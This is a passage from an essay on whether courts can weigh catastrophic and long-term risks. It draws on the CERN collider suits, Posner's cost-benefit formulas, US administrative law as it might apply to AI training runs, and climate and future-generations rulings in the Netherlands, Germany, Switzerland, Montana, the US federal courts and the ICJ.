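A German woman who challenged CERN's atom smasher lost because she could not explain coherently how it would cause a disaster, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). The court held that the state doesn't have to disprove every warning by experiment, because that would make basic research impossible. Most physicists ruled out the danger, and the minority who didn't claimed only that nobody had refuted their theories. Judges could check whether the government had looked at the evidence,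 but could not replace its assessment with their own. A later court in Germany also rejected the challenge, relying on CERN's own safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

These principles help protect people against a danger that many experts take seriously, but they offer little protection when most of the experts belong to the field being challenged. The government that judged the collider safe was also one of the 20 that ran CERN.

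### Whether a judge could weigh the end of the world

Eric Johnson, a law professor, thinks courts should have decided whether the collider was safe. He cites as precedent a 1946 dispute between a railway and a coal company in Kentucky. The company was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above the track. The trial judge heard similar numbers of experts on each side and refused to stop the work, because a disaster would require a landslide to coincide with a passing train. The appeals court disagreed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

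Taken literally, that principle would also close the railway, since trains sometimes kill people. The case is still good evidence that judges can stop an activity because of risk alone. But landslides are a familiar hazard, and the experts in Kentucky were evenly divided.

Richard Posner, who was a federal appeals judge, had put the test for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until trial, into a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the order if:

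P × harm to the plaintiff without it > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant with it

Suppose a year's delay would cost a laboratory $1 billion. At $14.2 million for each of 8 billion lives, extinction would cost about $114 quadrillion. The expected cost of extinction then equals the cost of delay when the chance that the plaintiff is right is about 1 in 114 million. By this calculation, a judge who thought the danger more likely than that should stop the machine.

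Multiplying a loss by its probability gives no useful guidance if the loss of humanity is infinite. CERN's physicists had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Johnson points out that a judge could read this as a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss zero, or as one in a trillion, which makes it infinite, so the same finding would justify either ruling. Every probability above zero also gives the same infinite expected loss, so a crank's theory counts for as much as a serious warning.

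The defendant can also claim an infinite harm. Johnson reports that Stephen Hawking called the collider vital to the survival of the human race. If both sides claim infinite harm, the formula gives no answer.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner gave human extinction a finite cost. He valued each life at $50,000, because he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid tiny risks, and doubled the total to allow for future people. He used this total to assess the older collider at Brookhaven, assuming a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in each of ten years. Johnson objects that an unlikely death is as great a loss as a likely one, and shows how much the result depends on the inputs. The table uses Posner's probability throughout.

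| Value of human life | Loss if everyone dies | Net value of the Brookhaven collider |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's $50,000 a person, doubled for future people | $600 trillion | −$100 million |
| $35,000 a person, doubled, with research benefits 40% higher | $420 trillion | +$950 million |
| $5 million a person, leaving out future people | $30 quadrillion | −$30 billion |
| $129,000 for each year of life over the next 5 billion years | $3.9 septillion | −$4 quintillion |

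Johnson's total for the second row is $1.1 billion, but he seems to have left out the doubling. His point still holds after the correction, because a small change in the guesses turns a loss into a large gain. He also notes that American law generally awards nothing for death itself, so an instant end of the world might count as no loss.

Posner didn't expect judges to do this arithmetic in lawsuits. He wanted Congress to consider a board that would review dangerous experiments and forbid those that posed an undue risk to human survival. That proposal is more convincing than his figures because elected representatives would create the board and could tell it how to value the loss.

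### Judging the experts instead of the physics

Johnson accepts that no judge could check the physics in a hearing that might take place within ten days. The usual tests for expert evidence don't help. Judges ask whether a theory can be tested, but testing this one could cause the catastrophe the plaintiff fears. They also ask whether scientists generally accept it, but the plaintiff is challenging the scientists' own conduct.

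He proposes that judges look at how the experts reached their conclusion, and ask:

1. Is the underlying theory too new to rely on?
2. Could the work contain ordinary mistakes?
3. Did the group discourage doubt?
4. Did the authors have something to gain?

Johnson thinks CERN does badly on these questions. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but by 2001 others had argued that CERN's might. CERN's reviewers then argued that any black holes would evaporate. When a leading theorist questioned whether they would, the reviewers moved to a third argument in 2008. Everyone who wrote the main papers behind that argument had a link to CERN. Johnson says a drug company that defended its product's safety this way would cause a scandal.

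He also describes why a physicist with private doubts would keep quiet. Her colleagues would laugh at her if she spoke out and the machine was safe, and if she was right, she wouldn't live long enough to benefit much from it.

This is a good way to decide how much to trust a safety report, and it suits judges, who routinely assess witnesses. It is much less useful for deciding whether to stop an experiment. Any large laboratory is full of people who want it to succeed, so the same evidence would count against harmless projects. Changing an argument after criticism can also be a sign of honest science. Proof of bias could persuade a judge that a claimed risk of one in a billion is unreliable without showing whether the true risk is one in a thousand or zero. Johnson thinks the odds of disaster were slim, and he takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the collider.

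Even a judge who knew the probability of catastrophe would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and she would have no more right than the physicists to decide that for 8 billion people. She could avoid that decision by ordering a short delay while people with no stake in the project reviewed it. That would leave the final decision to an elected government, though it might have to be persuaded to make it.

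### American law after 2024

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means. The decision did not end deference to agencies on questions of fact.

Suppose Congress told an agency to prevent "unreasonable risks" from AI models, and the agency blocked a training run because it estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass deaths. The company could argue that a half-trained system isn't yet a "model", and a judge would settle that without deferring to the agency. If the company instead argued that the risk was 1 in 100,000, the judge would probably defer to the agency's estimate, as in *Baltimore Gas*. The agency would also have some freedom to decide what is "unreasonable", because the Supreme Court accepts that Congress can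 use such words to give agencies discretion. *Loper Bright* therefore mostly helps companies that dispute an agency's powers, and gives legislators a reason to spell those powers out.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made suits like Sancho's harder. An agency had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, mainly to carry oil, without fully studying the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court held that judges must defer substantially to agencies on what a NEPA study covers, and that a flawed study doesn't necessarily require a court to overturn the project's approval. NEPA wouldn't apply to a private company that trains an AI model with its own money and without federal control, because that isn't a federal action.

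Johnson named artificially intelligent machines among the dangers that a judge might one day have to consider. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the best-known suit over a frontier AI developer's direction, is about promises he says its founders made. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the company's restructuring while the case awaited trial.

A plaintiff suing an AI company over catastrophic risk would have some advantages over Wagner. OpenAI and Anthropic are within reach of Californian courts, have no immunity and control their own models. The plaintiff could cite the attack on Hugging Face as a real accident, and Amodei's 25% estimate of things going very badly is hard to dismiss as a fringe view. She could also sue in a state court, where the federal rules on standing don't apply.

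She would struggle most to find a law the company had broken, because no American statute limits how much catastrophic risk a company may impose. She would have to rely on old principles such as the one from the Kentucky coal case, and persuade a judge that a particular training run was dangerous enough to stop. The company would argue that a California court order cannot bind a developer in China, and the judge would have to decide whether stopping one company made anyone safer.

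## Courts and the rights of future generations

People who sue governments over climate change have had a similar problem, because few laws state how much warming a government may risk. Many have relied instead on constitutions and human rights treaties, which judges in some countries can use to overrule a legislature. LSE's *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation 2025 Snapshot* (2025) counts 276 climate cases that reached supreme and constitutional courts between 2015 and 2024, more than 80% of them with government defendants. These cases are the best evidence on whether judges may hold a government to a limit on long-term risk that elected politicians did not choose.

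### The Dutch order to cut emissions by 25%

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government on behalf of 886 citizens, as IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules* reports. The government was following the EU's target of cutting emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. Urgenda demanded a 25% cut, the bottom of the range that the UN's climate scientists had given for developed countries.

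A court in The Hague ordered the 25% cut in 2015, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch constitution requires judges to apply. The government objected that the ruling was in effect an order to pass laws. According to ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, the Supreme Court answered that judges may decide whether the state is meeting its legal obligations, and that the government could still choose how to reach the target.

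The Dutch government closed one coal plant in 2019 instead of 2024 and doubled its green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands* reports that it met the target of a 25% cut in emissions by the end of 2020. Emissions rose again after the Covid lockdowns, and in later years the cut fell below 25%.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to judges choosing the limit themselves. Scientists can estimate which cuts would probably keep warming below 2°C, but someone has to choose 2°C and decide how much of the work a small, rich country should do. Dutch politicians had chosen a 20% cut, and the judges required 25%. Their strongest justification was that the government had itself aimed for 30% until 2011 and never properly explained why less had become enough. The extra cut came to about 11 million tonnes a year, or 0.02% of the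 world's emissions, but the Supreme Court held that every country must do its part.

### Germany's carbon budget and later freedom

In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided the Neubauer case, named after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) notes that some complainants were very young and that others lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. German law required emissions to fall 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly limits until then. It left the years after 2030 almost entirely to a later government plan, although the country had committed to climate neutrality by 2050.

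The judges rejected the complainants' argument that the law did too little to protect their lives. They agreed that the state must protect people from climate change, but gave parliament leeway in how to do it. They found that parliament's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, was not plainly inadequate.

They won because of how the law would restrict their freedom after 2030. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air, so any temperature goal leaves a limited amount that people can still emit, called a carbon budget. Suppose a country has 60 units left and emits 10 a year. The table shows what happens if it starts steady cuts now or waits four years.

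| | Cuts start now | Cuts start in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Units emitted before the cuts begin | 0 | 40 |
| Units left | 60 | 20 |
| Years from the first cut to zero emissions | 12 | 4 |
| Cut needed each year | 0.8 units | 2.5 units |

People who start cutting emissions late have to cut them three times as fast. Because nearly everything we do still causes emissions, a government that starts late might have to restrict travel, heating and building drastically. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2021 that one generation may not use up most of the carbon budget while doing little of the work of reducing emissions. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how emissions would fall after 2030.

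Within months, Parliament amended the law to raise the 2030 target to 65% and bring neutrality forward to 2045, neither of which the judges had required. In 2024 it relaxed the law by dropping the binding yearly limits for each sector of the economy.

The reasoning does not depend on whether unborn people have rights, because the complainants were defending their own freedom later in life. The judges said that the state's duty to protect life can extend to future generations, but only as a general duty that gives no particular unborn person a claim.

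They also refused to let Germany excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Since no country can stop warming alone, each must act and avoid giving the others a reason not to. AI companies that carry on because a rival would do so anyway make a similar excuse. The comparison is imperfect, though, because every tonne Germany doesn't emit helps a little, whereas a careful company that stops may let a careless one finish first.

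### How politicians reacted in Switzerland and Montana

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women and four individual women took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights over climate change. In April 2024 the court accepted the association's complaint but rejected those of the four women, because it set an especially high threshold for individuals who claim to be victims of climate change. It found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had never quantified its emissions limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It also found that the Swiss courts had denied the association a proper hearing. The court ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs and let the country choose its own climate measures.

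The National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, accused the European judges of "judicial activism". In August 2024 the government said that Switzerland already met the ruling's requirements on climate policy. It still paid the costs and submitted reports, as International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* describes. Several climate laws that predated the ruling came into force in 2025. The Committee of Ministers, through which member governments supervise compliance with such rulings, found the measures insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

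Swiss politicians had better grounds than most to complain about the ruling, because 51.6% of voters had rejected a stricter carbon dioxide law in a 2021 referendum. The judges can reply that they told Switzerland to state an emissions limit and left its voters considerable freedom to choose it.

Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", but the legislature had barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed the environmental effects of projects such as mines. Sixteen young people sued, and in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court ruled for them 6–1 (Jones Day, *Montana Supreme Court Holds State Constitution Includes Protections Against Climate Change*, 2025). The court held that the constitutional right "includes a stable climate system" (quoted in Montana Audubon, *Held v. Montana ruling upheld by Montana Supreme Court*, 2024).

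The *Held v. Montana* ruling struck down the legislature's ban on considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews, but it didn't require officials to reject any mine. Governor Greg Gianforte predicted "perpetual lawsuits" and accused the court of intruding on the legislature's right to make policy (Montana Governor's Office's *Gov. Gianforte Statement on Held v. Montana Ruling* (2024)). In 2025 the legislature rewrote its law on environmental reviews.

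### Why the American federal case failed

*Juliana v. United States* began in 2015, when 21 young people, an environmental organization and a "representative of future generations" sued the federal government. They claimed a constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life" and asked the court to order the government to plan an end to fossil fuel emissions.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the two judges in the majority accepted most of the plaintiffs' facts, including that officials had known of the danger of climate change since 1965 and had promoted fossil fuels anyway. Flooding had forced one plaintiff to leave his home several times, and the judges counted this as a personal injury even though climate change affects everyone. They still concluded, "reluctantly", that the plaintiffs could not sue, because a federal court had no power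 to order the plan they wanted for ending emissions. Such a plan would involve decisions about public transport, energy and much else, and judges would have to supervise it for decades. The majority thought these decisions belonged to Congress and the president, and that the plaintiffs should take their case to them or to the voters.

The American judges also saw no legal standard for deciding whether a plan was good enough. The plaintiffs' experts had proposed a measurable target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, down from a level already above 410, but the judges were not persuaded to enforce it.

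Judge Josephine Staton disagreed, comparing the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid approaches. She argued that the constitution forbids the government to destroy the nation wilfully. The majority replied that the end of the republic would injure all citizens equally, so probably none of them could sue over it. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing over a risk of extinction, because they could not show an individual injury such as a flooded house. In 2024 the same appeals court ordered the case dismissed for good, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

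### Two opinions from the World Court

In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits a country to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges recognized that these weapons could destroy all civilization, and said that using them would generally break the laws of war. But they could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in self-defence when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split 7–7 on this part of the opinion, which was adopted on the president's casting vote.

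The judges thus left open the situation that matters most, since a government that uses nuclear weapons will almost certainly say that its country's survival depends on it. Many of the people it endangers live in countries that are not in the war. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and complete it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out its Castle Bravo nuclear test, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to do so. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without considering disarmament, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them.

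Vanuatu, another Pacific state, led the request for the second opinion after a campaign that young people started. The judges delivered it on 23 July 2025, according to Germanwatch's *From Courtrooms to COP30* (2025). They advised unanimously that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies, and that a state that fails to do so may owe reparations. International IDEA points out that advisory opinions are not binding, though judges elsewhere can cite them.

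In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ could rely on treaties with a stated temperature goal and on science that governments had formally endorsed. When it considered nuclear weapons in 1996, no treaty banned them everywhere, and the judges had no agreed measure of how much danger was too much. The duty to prevent serious harm to other countries is older than the climate treaties, so a state that hosts a dangerous laboratory arguably owes it too. But people in other countries who wanted the ICJ to enforce that duty would need a government to bring the case, and the host state would have to accept the court's authority.

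### Constitutions that mention future generations

In some countries judges can rely on a constitutional clause about future generations. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler found that 81 of 196 constitutions, or 41%, mentioned future generations in 2021 (*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Such clauses became more common from the early 1990s. Older ones mostly appear in preambles about liberty or the nation, while newer ones tend to give the state a duty, usually towards the environment or natural resources.

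These clauses have had less effect than one might expect from their number. Araújo and Koessler found no case in which judges had enforced rights held by future generations themselves. Norway's constitution says that the state should safeguard the environment for future generations, and in 2020 its Supreme Court agreed that the clause has legal force. But the court set a very high threshold for applying the clause and allowed oil exploration in the Barents Sea to continue.

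Some lawyers think it is a mistake to speak of future generations' rights. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that state duties can protect future conditions without giving rights to people who don't exist yet. Neubauer supports this view, because the complainants won by combining a state duty with the freedoms of living people.

Legal academics think the law should protect future generations more than it does. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked over 500 of them, at leading universities in the English-speaking world, to rate from 0 to 100 how much the law protects various groups and how much it should. The protection they wanted for people in the far future was two and a half to three times the level they thought the law gives now, and about equal to the level they thought people alive today receive. Of those surveyed, 74.5% thought that the law could predictably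 influence the world a hundred or more years ahead, and 40.9% thought it could do so a thousand years ahead (Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022)). A survey of over 1,000 American adults also found strong support for more protection, among both liberals and conservatives.

Martínez and Winter call this a "democratic mandate", which seems too strong. Like the Australians who wanted AI to be as safe as flying, their respondents did not have to give anything up to ask for more protection. The respondents also said what the law should do without saying whether judges or legislators should decide how to do it.

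### Waldron's objection and the missing voters

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to letting judges strike down laws that they think violate rights. He argues that reasonable people disagree about what rights require, and that elections give every citizen an equal say when a legislature settles the matter. Citizens lose that equal say when a few judges can overrule everyone else. Judges often disagree too, and they also decide by majority vote, as in a 5–4 ruling, but among far fewer people.

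Almeida Ribeiro (2022), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, draws on Waldron to question the comparison that defenders of constitutional limits often make with Ulysses. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that the sirens' song would overpower his judgement. Almeida Ribeiro instead imagines Carl, a scholar who cannot decide whether future generations have rights. With a deadline approaching, Carl picks one view and tells his publisher, so that he can't change his mind. Ulysses was protecting himself from weakness, but Carl is cutting short an honest disagreement with himself. A country that writes one side of a reasonable dispute into its constitution cuts short its citizens' disagreement in the same way.

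Almeida Ribeiro, a judge on Portugal's Constitutional Court, defends stricter judicial review of laws that harm future generations. People who don't yet exist cannot vote or punish politicians, and today's majority might be a minority if every generation could take part. He therefore suggests that judges treat future generations as an endangered minority, much as courts give special protection to groups that voters have reason to neglect.

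Waldron's assumptions leave room for courts to protect future generations. His argument against judicial review is directed at societies where democratic institutions work reasonably well and every adult can vote, and no extension of the vote could include people born in 2100. However, even if a legislature ignores them, judges may not represent them any better. Today's politicians appoint judges from the same generation as the voters. Judges' advantages are that they don't face an election in two years, have to give reasons, and must answer claims that politicians can ignore.

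A constitution that is hard to amend also binds the future generations it is meant to protect, who may want something different. This is a good objection to a permanent ceiling on public debt, but a much weaker one to a limit on extinction risk, because extinction is irreversible, while later voters could still repeal a limit they found too strict.

Judges have done less for foreigners alive today, who also have no vote, than for future generations. The German court declined to decide whether Germany had any duty to the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal. On the day of the Swiss ruling, the European Court of Human Rights also rejected a complaint by young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries, partly because the other countries had no general duty to protect people outside their territory.

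### Risks with no agreed budget

In Neubauer, the German judges did not have to choose how much warming was acceptable, because parliament had adopted the temperature goal from the Paris Agreement. UN scientists had converted such goals into global carbon budgets with stated probabilities, and official advisers had calculated Germany's share. The emissions allowed by the law would have used up most of that share by 2030, but the judges found no breach of the duty to protect the climate because the estimate was uncertain.

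No legislature has adopted a comparable goal for extinction. If one capped the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 1%, the country would be within the limit by the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, but at three times the limit by the median AI expert's estimate of 3%. A judge would in effect decide the case by choosing which group to believe. Without a cap, she would also have to choose the limit, and no law would help her decide between Ines and Tom.

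A risk also differs from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which stays in the air and leaves less room for later emissions. If a country runs an experiment with a 1% chance of killing everyone and nobody dies, it has done something terrible to the people it endangered, but it has used up nothing that later people need. The German argument about freedom therefore doesn't apply to a single gamble.

The argument that today's emissions restrict future freedom also applies to other lasting dangers. Once a company publishes a model that helps people make viruses, nobody can recall it. Later governments might have to screen every DNA order, license ordinary laboratories or monitor private computers. Today's permission would then restrict freedom in the future. A court could ask how the government plans to deal with that without first settling how likely an attack is.

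Some of the other orders could work without an agreed estimate. Judges could strike down a law that stops officials from studying a danger, as they did in Montana, or tell a government to state its limit, as they did with Switzerland. The German court also held that when the science is uncertain, lawmakers must take into account even indications of serious or irreversible harm, if they are reliable enough. A German government that ignored warnings from the people who build advanced AI would have trouble meeting that standard.

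But a parliament could consider those warnings carefully, state a limit of 1 in 10 and claim to have complied. The German judges said they would have rejected a climate policy that gave up on neutrality, so they might also reject a 1 in 10 limit as plainly inadequate. But if parliament chose 1 in 10,000 and the complainants wanted 1 in 10 million, the judges would have no agreed goal to hold parliament to.
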